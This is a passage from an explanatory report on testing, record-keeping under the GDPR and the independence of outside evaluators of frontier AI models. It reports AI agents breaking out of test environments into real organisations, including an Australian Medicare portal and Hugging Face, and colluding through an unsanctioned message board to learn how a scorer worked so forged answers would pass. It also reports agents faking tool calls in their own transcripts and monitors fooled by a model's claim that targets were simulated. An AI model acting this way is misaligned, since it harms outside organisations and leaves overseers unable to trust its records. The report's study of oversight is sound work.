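Developers can also release a product in stages and use the results of each stage to justify the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) discusses how Bishop and colleagues use this approach, which they call "confidence bootstrapping", with conservative inference to limit the risk as a fleet of autonomous vehicles grows. Tern's company might start with 1 percent of its users and expand if auditors find no serious failures.

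### Failures too rare to measure

Some requirements are so strict that no practical amount of testing could show that a system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the paper was prompted by requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour or cycle. To show that a system meets the hourly requirement, a single machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure. Substantial confidence that a system meets such a requirement therefore depends on evidence beyond observed safe operation.

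Autonomous vehicles face the same difficulty. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates above about one per 7 million miles. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but adding these to the real miles would be justified only if the simulator reproduced rare accidents correctly.

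Conservative inference does not remove the limit. An assessor might start out 50 percent confident that a catastrophic reply is far rarer than one in a billion conversations. After a month of 10 million conversations without a catastrophic reply, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is below one in a billion rises to only 50.2 percent. Showing that the rate is this low from the record alone would take all of Tern's traffic for 25 years, with every conversation checked.

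The failure rates of separately tested safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose Tern's model fails to refuse a dangerous request 10 percent of the time, and the classifier misses 20 percent of dangerous replies. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 2 percent. But a disguised request may get past both safeguards, and without evidence of independence, *R-BED* allows only the conclusion that the joint failure rate is between 0 and 10 percent. Proving that two safeguards almost never fail together can require as much testing as proving that the whole system is safe.

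### Applications to AI models

Recent studies have applied several of these methods to AI models, though mainly to combine one test with another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues grouped two coding tests and two reading tests in a hierarchical model and applied it to four language models. GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on the other, so its estimated reliability depends heavily on the kind of task users give it. They had no data on real use and based the assumed mix of tasks on the sizes of the tests. They also assumed that every task begins in a new session, which rules out long conversations and most work by agents.

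The method estimates the chance of completing several tasks in a row, which may matter more to a user than the average score. If the tasks are independent, a model that succeeds on 90 percent of them has a 35 percent chance of completing ten in a row.

Anyone applying such a model to real conversations also has to decide how to group them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that broad groups may hide differences, while narrow ones need more data to give precise estimates. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) recommends adding production logs to later rounds of testing and grouping them by meaning when data are scarce. It acknowledges that such grouping treats all the conversations in a group as equivalent.

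Zhao proposes a fuller combination of monitoring and testing, using a customer-service assistant as an example. Operational records would show how often customers ask each kind of question, while targeted tests would cover rare but serious cases. A hierarchical model would stabilise the estimates for small groups of customers. A language model could grade most conversations, and experts could check a sample for biases that automated graders share, since agreement among those graders cannot reveal them. The assistant would pass only if the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of serious failures were below 2.5 percent, which would require 119 independent conversations with no serious failures. Zhao presents this as a research programme and says that nobody has yet validated the complete method.

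## May records of tests and of real use be put to a second use?

A company can fit a hierarchical model using only counts, but it needs the transcripts and logs to look later for a failure nobody was counting. These records can contain a customer's medical history or an outside evaluator's secret test questions, so the company has to ask whether it may search them as well as whether the search would be useful.

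### How Anthropic found break-ins in its old tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find hidden information, the "flag". Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

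Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day they found that Claude had broken into three real organisations, starting in April. The break-ins involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. One model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and another released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. When Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

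The score in such a test depends on whether the model finds the flag, so it may not show whose computers the model searched. Transcripts and network logs can show this, and Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts. A random check of 1 percent of runs would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a check of 10 percent would have less than a 50 percent chance.

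The July search was incomplete too, because the AI agent Anthropic had used to speed it up missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. The tests contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47 percent of serious incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The people who designed this search also already knew what those four looked like.

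Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents after studying the same records more closely. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its chain of thought. Staff later restarted the models from chosen points in the stored transcripts and altered the evidence the models saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied solely on "what Claude said it believed". This kind of experiment requires the complete transcript, including what the model's tools returned, and a working copy of the same model version.

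Anthropic also used the transcripts to check whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the target was simulated. When staff removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50 percent. But the monitor caught an internal research model's attack only because that model wrote that it had caused harm, and it flagged nothing when it saw just the actions and their results. Anyone who uses a language model to search old records should therefore search them both with and without the chain of thought.

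The incidents also became test items. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study, although this could contaminate tests based on it.

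### The Medicare case

OpenAI searched its records after the Hugging Face attack and found break-ins by its own agents. In June 2026, one agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test of its abilities. After failing to get some of the information, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

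TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the break-in occurred on 18 June, and that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10September. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI found the break-in through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At a parliamentary hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

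If OpenAI had deleted its test records after 30 days, the evidence would have disappeared on 18 July, more than three weeks before anyone found it. But searching records on this scale is expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised processors. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

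OpenAI now has alarms that go off during a test if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon credits them with letting the company tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. Live alarms are faster than searching records, but they catch only what their designers expected, so a developer still needs the records to look for anything else.

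Sometimes the useful record belongs to someone other than the AI developer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Wikis keep such histories so that editors can undo changes, but here the history let outsiders study an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed, using evidence that the company did not control.

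### How Clio summarises conversations

Tests involve no customers, but a test that reaches the real internet can collect outsiders' data. Anthropic withheld most of its incident transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. Records of real use contain personal information. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising these records, is designed to remove it.

Clio takes a random sample of conversations, and a Claude model answers a few set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted. The model is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. If Tern's company used such a tool, a mother's long exchange about her daughter's fever might become "the user asks how much of a painkiller to give a child". A second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and sorts the summaries into groups. Claude then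 reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, such as "doses of children's medicines". Clio drops groups with too few conversations or users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for identifying details. Analysts can then browse the groups under broader headings.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Its accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are messier. The experiment tested whether Clio could identify topics, which is easier than noticing a bad reply.

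The summaries leave out much of what Tern's company needs to know. The summary of the mother's conversation omits the dose, so nobody can check it. Analysts could have the model also assess whether each dose was dangerous, but they would have to think of this while the conversations still existed and trust the model's medical judgement. The minimum group size also hides rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous dose, a sample of one million contains about ten. A tool that drops groups of fewer than 50 will either drop those ten or put them in a larger group of ordinary questions about doses.

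Clio's privacy protections depend on models following their instructions, and they lack the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Even so, Clio's output exposes far less than a folder of transcripts. But for some purposes a developer needs the transcripts. Williams and colleagues could not have replayed conversations with a new model if they had kept only summaries. OpenAI also wants to use lessons from limited releases to build stronger evaluations before it gives more people access, and a realistic test item often has to preserve the user's wording.

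### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts such reuse through the principle of purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with those purposes.

A new purpose can still be compatible with the original one. Unless the person has consented to the new use or a law provides for it, Article 6(4) requires the company to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist, such as encryption. The regulation gives no formula for weighing these factors.

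Suppose Tern's company collected the mother's conversation to answer her question. Checking the reply for a dangerous dose is close to that purpose and could protect her daughter. Using the conversation to test the next version is less closely related, although staff could reduce the risk by first removing the names and the town. Sending the full transcript to an outside laboratory would be much harder to justify. The conversation also contains health data, which Article 9 forbids companies to process, even for a purpose that passes the compatibility test, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

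The GDPR's rules on reuse are looser for research. Article 5(1)(b) treats later use for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers follow the safeguards in Article 89(1). They must use no more data than they need, and must work without identifying people where the research allows. Under the regulation's preamble, research includes technological development and privately funded work. A developer could therefore argue that all its safety testing is research. The argument seems plausible for a study with a published method, like the one by Williams and colleagues, but weak for a routine check that decides whether a product can go on sale.

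Anonymous data fall outside the regulation, but deleting a name rarely makes a conversation anonymous. A user who mentions her rare disease, her job and her village may be easy to identify. Clio's group descriptions are more likely to count as anonymous, although the company has to process personal data to produce them.

A company can avoid many of these arguments by stating its purposes in advance. If Tern's owner tells users at the start that it will check conversations for dangerous replies and use some of them to test future versions, testing is one of the original purposes. The company still needs a legal basis for that testing, and a vague promise to "improve our services" may not be specific enough. Military testers gain a similar advantage by naming the flights they want to use before the contractor flies them.

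### Consent and contracts

Some developers let users decide whether their conversations may be used to train models. Permission to train does not obviously cover other uses, such as showing a transcript to an outside evaluator, so developers should ask about those separately.

Relying on consent can also distort the sample. Suppose 60 percent of Tern's users agree to let the company study their conversations, and Tern gives bad advice in 10 of every 100,000 of those conversations. Among the users who refuse, perhaps because they discuss more private matters, the rate is 20 per 100,000. The true overall rate is 14 per 100,000, but the company will estimate 10. It cannot measure the difference from the conversations it is allowed to read, so it should at least report how many users refused.

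If the mother later withdraws her consent or deletes her chat, the company may have to find every copy, including the one an engineer turned into a test item. Removing items changes the test, so the company should compare two versions of Tern only on items used to test both.

Business customers can impose stricter limits. If a hospital builds Tern into its own service and decides how to use patients' data, Tern's owner is normally a "processor" under the GDPR. Article 28 allows a processor to handle personal data only on its customer's documented instructions, so the company cannot decide on its own to turn the hospital's conversations into tests. If the contract requires zero retention, the company will have no transcripts to reuse.

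Outside evaluators, in turn, worry about the records developers keep. A laboratory that writes 500 secret prompts may want to use them on several companies' models, so it could require Tern's owner to delete its copies of the prompts after the test. But if Irregular had required this of Anthropic, the July search would have had to rely on whatever logs Irregular kept.

A better contract would let the developer store the prompts in a separate archive, closed to the engineers who train and tune models. A small security team could search the archive for incidents, and both parties would receive a log of each search. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. If it works, this monitoring should reduce the need for later searches.

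### How long should companies keep records, and who should see them?

The case for keeping records for a long time is strongest for test records. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in, and nobody knows how far back investigators will have to search next time. Once a company has removed outsiders' data, it can keep most of these records for years with little harm to anyone's privacy. It still has to guard them well, because transcripts of cybersecurity tests may contain working attacks.

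Long retention is harder to justify for customers' conversations. Thieves can steal them, employees can misuse them, and courts can order a company to hand them over. The GDPR also prohibits keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose of processing it requires, with some allowance for research. But the company still needs to keep some ordinary conversations to calculate a rate.

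As a compromise, a company could keep a small random sample of conversations from users who have agreed, with identifying details removed. If Tern's company kept one conversation in 1,000, it would have 120,000 after a year. At a rate of 0.6 percent, about 720 of them would contain invented references, enough to estimate that rate well. Only about one would contain a dangerous dose, so the sample could not replace live monitoring for rare failures.

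Sharing records widely lets outsiders find what a developer missed, but each copy increases the risk of a leak and may spread secret test items. Controlled access avoids some of these risks. For the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) had investigators work on OpenAI's premises for six days. Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period. This wider access matters because Anthropic's first search missed an entire set of tests.

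### What a record must contain

A transcript alone is often not enough for a later analyst. The company should store the following information with it:

| Information | Later use |
|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt, safeguards and settings | Identify the product tested and run it again |
| Every tool call and its result | Reconstruct what an agent did |
| Network connections during the run | Find tests that reached outside systems |
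| How the conversation entered the collection, and with what probability | Estimate how common a failure is |
| The grader, its instructions and the definition of failure | Compare verdicts or grade again |
| An identifier shared by all copies | Avoid double counting and carry out deletions |
| Permitted purposes, consent or contract terms, and deletion date | Decide whether a new use is allowed |
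| Who has seen the record, and which models have trained on it | Decide whether it can still be a test item |

The company has to record what actually happened, since its plans may be wrong. Anthropic stated in its prompts that Claude had no internet access. If staff had copied that statement into a field for network access and then searched for runs with internet access, they would have missed every run in which Claude attacked a real organisation.

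## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI models?

Anthropic and OpenAI first investigated break-ins by their models themselves, using records that outsiders could not see. Anyone who wants to check such an investigation needs the company's permission, which the company can refuse or grant with conditions.

Suppose Tern's owner asks an outside laboratory to check its claim that the chatbot rarely recommends a dangerous dose. The laboratory's independence depends on who paid for the work, who picked the laboratory, who decided which doses count as dangerous, what its staff could see and for how long, and who could edit or block the report. It also depends on personal ties, since the staff may own shares in the company or hope to work there. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. For example, the laboratory might refuse payment and publish whatever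 it likes, but have only two days to work.

Evaluators with access to a model can write new prompts and collect their own evidence, but only the developer holds the records of training and real use, so evaluators have to ask for them and then find out whether they are complete. Even a test of the model can depend partly on the developer's word. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was doing badly on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist also increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

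### Government institutes

The US and British governments run testing institutes that do not need developers' money. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. It signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. In 2024 it published its first results, from a test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it ran jointly with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

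According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, an Anthropic model completed 90 percent of cybersecurity tasks at the non-expert level and 36 percent at the apprentice level. When testers tried to bypass its safeguards, it gave "answers that should have been prevented". The institutes therefore published an unflattering finding about a company that had voluntarily given them access.

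But a developer that dislikes such findings can leave a voluntary agreement. Governments also have their own interests. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute at the time, described its mission as fuelling "continued American innovation while preventing malicious use". Even when an institute tests a released model, it uses its own prompts, so the results cannot be used to measure how often customers encounter a failure.

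### What outsiders could learn about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to examine a developer's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

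OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to break into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a software repository they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

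Within hours, these agents had worked out how to forge the secret strings, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 of them joined the attack, hoping that records at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. The investigators inferred this motive from the agents' messages and chains of thought. Someone who saw only the break-in might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

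OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators could not tell from that sample how many agents had heard about the attack and stayed out of it. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators could then estimate that, of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 percent had joined it.

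They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 random messages from a copy of the board and searching for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. If 10 percent had been missing, they would have expected about ten messages with no matching transcript. OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so the check could not detect anything missing from both. Still, people who read only OpenAI's own account of the attack could not check its evidence at all.

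Some of the records were also unreliable because the agents had tampered with them. At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool calls, in which an agent appears to run one command but actually runs another. The investigators found only fakes that were obvious, small tests, and they could not rule out having missed better ones.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators warn that Sol made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and may have lied. Using another company's model would have reduced the risk of lying, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's software read its confidential records.

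OpenAI set the dates of the investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one, added at OpenAI's request, about whether ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. A US weapons contractor, by contrast, is not allowed to help set the criteria for an operational test. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's security, or whether OpenAI's response was adequate. They also did not examine agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training, which had gone on since May.

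OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They mark some redactions in the text, such as some details of how an internal model was trained and used, and say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. OpenAI's own report drew partly on their investigation, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it seems.

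The original plan was a two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they revised their report substantially each time. A report written after the first visit would have relied only on the 285 transcripts.

METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for another project at OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted anything from that summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had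 not verified this.

### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

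Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a model just before release is not enough. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some dangers also depend on how a company uses and supervises a model internally, including whether its monitors cover every agent.

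The hardest negotiations were about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the two people's account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

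A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work as an embedded evaluator. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The table below compares four arrangements at the two companies. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

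| Evaluator | Questions | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR chooses its methods and criteria | Six staff with employee-like access, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Limited to that task | Anthropic must approve |
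| METR at OpenAI | METR sets priorities within one reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | Six staff for four months, with agreed models, periods and employees | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous in the table. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

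Even this team cannot see customer data, so it cannot use customers' conversations to measure how often Claude fails in real use. OpenAI's description of its assessors' access listed model versions, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, but not customers' conversations. The public therefore has to rely on the developers' own counts of such failures.

An evaluator could test those counts without reading users' conversations. It could open ordinary Tern accounts, hold 100 conversations that end in a dangerous reply, and then ask the company how many its monitor had flagged. If the answer was 80, the monitor would probably miss about a fifth of similar failures. The company must not know which accounts belong to the evaluator until it is asked.

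### How OpenAI's arrangement fell short

Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements do not give them the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees.

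Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation continues. This makes it hard for a worried engineer to speak to Apollo in confidence. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to meet more people, and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships.

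Apollo also cannot publish information based only on what an OpenAI employee told it. If an engineer mentioned that one of OpenAI's monitors had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo would have to establish this from other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This disclosure would be useful, although it would not tell readers about the monitor.

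UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. However, a document can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and only OpenAI knows which of these led it to withhold the document.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around claims that evaluators can verify or falsify, which makes it clear what would count as a failure. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. However, a developer can leave out any claim that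 it could not defend. METR has more freedom in its work at OpenAI because it can follow whatever it finds in the training run, but OpenAI selected the run.

Interviews may have become harder still since October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC article. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

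### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows how much a company can redact while leaving an evaluator's conclusions intact. The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

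METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

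METR estimated from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores that progress had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Readers can see that the choice of models matters, but they cannot judge how strongly the redacted evidence supports the higher figure.

McCandlish's reason is plausible, and evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details themselves. AISI summarises advice from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators should explain their methods openly but hold back sensitive test data and techniques for defeating safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers or contaminate later tests. But evaluators following this advice decide what to withhold, whereas here Anthropic decided which evidence about itself the public could see.

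METR's access also let it see that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a less certain estimate than the public version of how much AI speeds up the company's research. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that a factor above two was described as plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

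The small difference between 1.97 and two mattered because of a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and tokens, which can be worth a great deal. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services in six days, and they say they could not have analysed so much data in that time without AI. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, so it depends less on developers than a hired firm would. However, a developer could still severely hamper an investigation by refusing to supply tokens.

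Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer financial ties to the company it will assess. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic likewise says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially, a condition Accenture seems unlikely to meet.

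Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual because its researchers will study the inside of models during training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

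Donations help nonprofits avoid such ties, but they are unpredictable. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. No evaluator would then lose all its income by displeasing one company. But the fund would have to be free to choose its evaluators, because a body run by developers might avoid the most critical ones. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who assesses them.

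### Does embedding lead to capture?

Regulators and auditors are captured when they come to serve the interests of the company they oversee. This can happen without bribery. An evaluator who works in the same office as the company's engineers for months may start to share their assumptions, or avoid a question that would upset people they like.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing it, and Gyges believes that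 METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

METR's published work suggests that it has remained independent of the companies it evaluates. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey on which Anthropic had relied. Its November review was also critical. This record is encouraging, but most of it predates the embedded team, and readers cannot tell from it which questions METR chose not to ask.

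Some of the measures that protect trade secrets may make embedded evaluators less independent. According to Clubic, METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. They are therefore poorly placed to notice if the team is becoming too sympathetic to its hosts. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An evaluator would then depend more on a single company and have less to compare it with. Comparisons between companies can be valuable. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge.

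Apollo responds to the worry about capture by arguing that outsiders without access could not assess these dangers at all. Apollo has an interest in saying so, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the events of 2026 support its argument. No one could have found the faked tool calls or the figure of 1.97 by sending prompts to a released model, so an evaluator that keeps its distance from the company may be impartial but able to assess very little.

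Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator, which can send someone else and order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish its criticism, but Anthropic decides how to respond and whether to invite METR back.

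## What do AI laws require of testing, monitoring and auditors?

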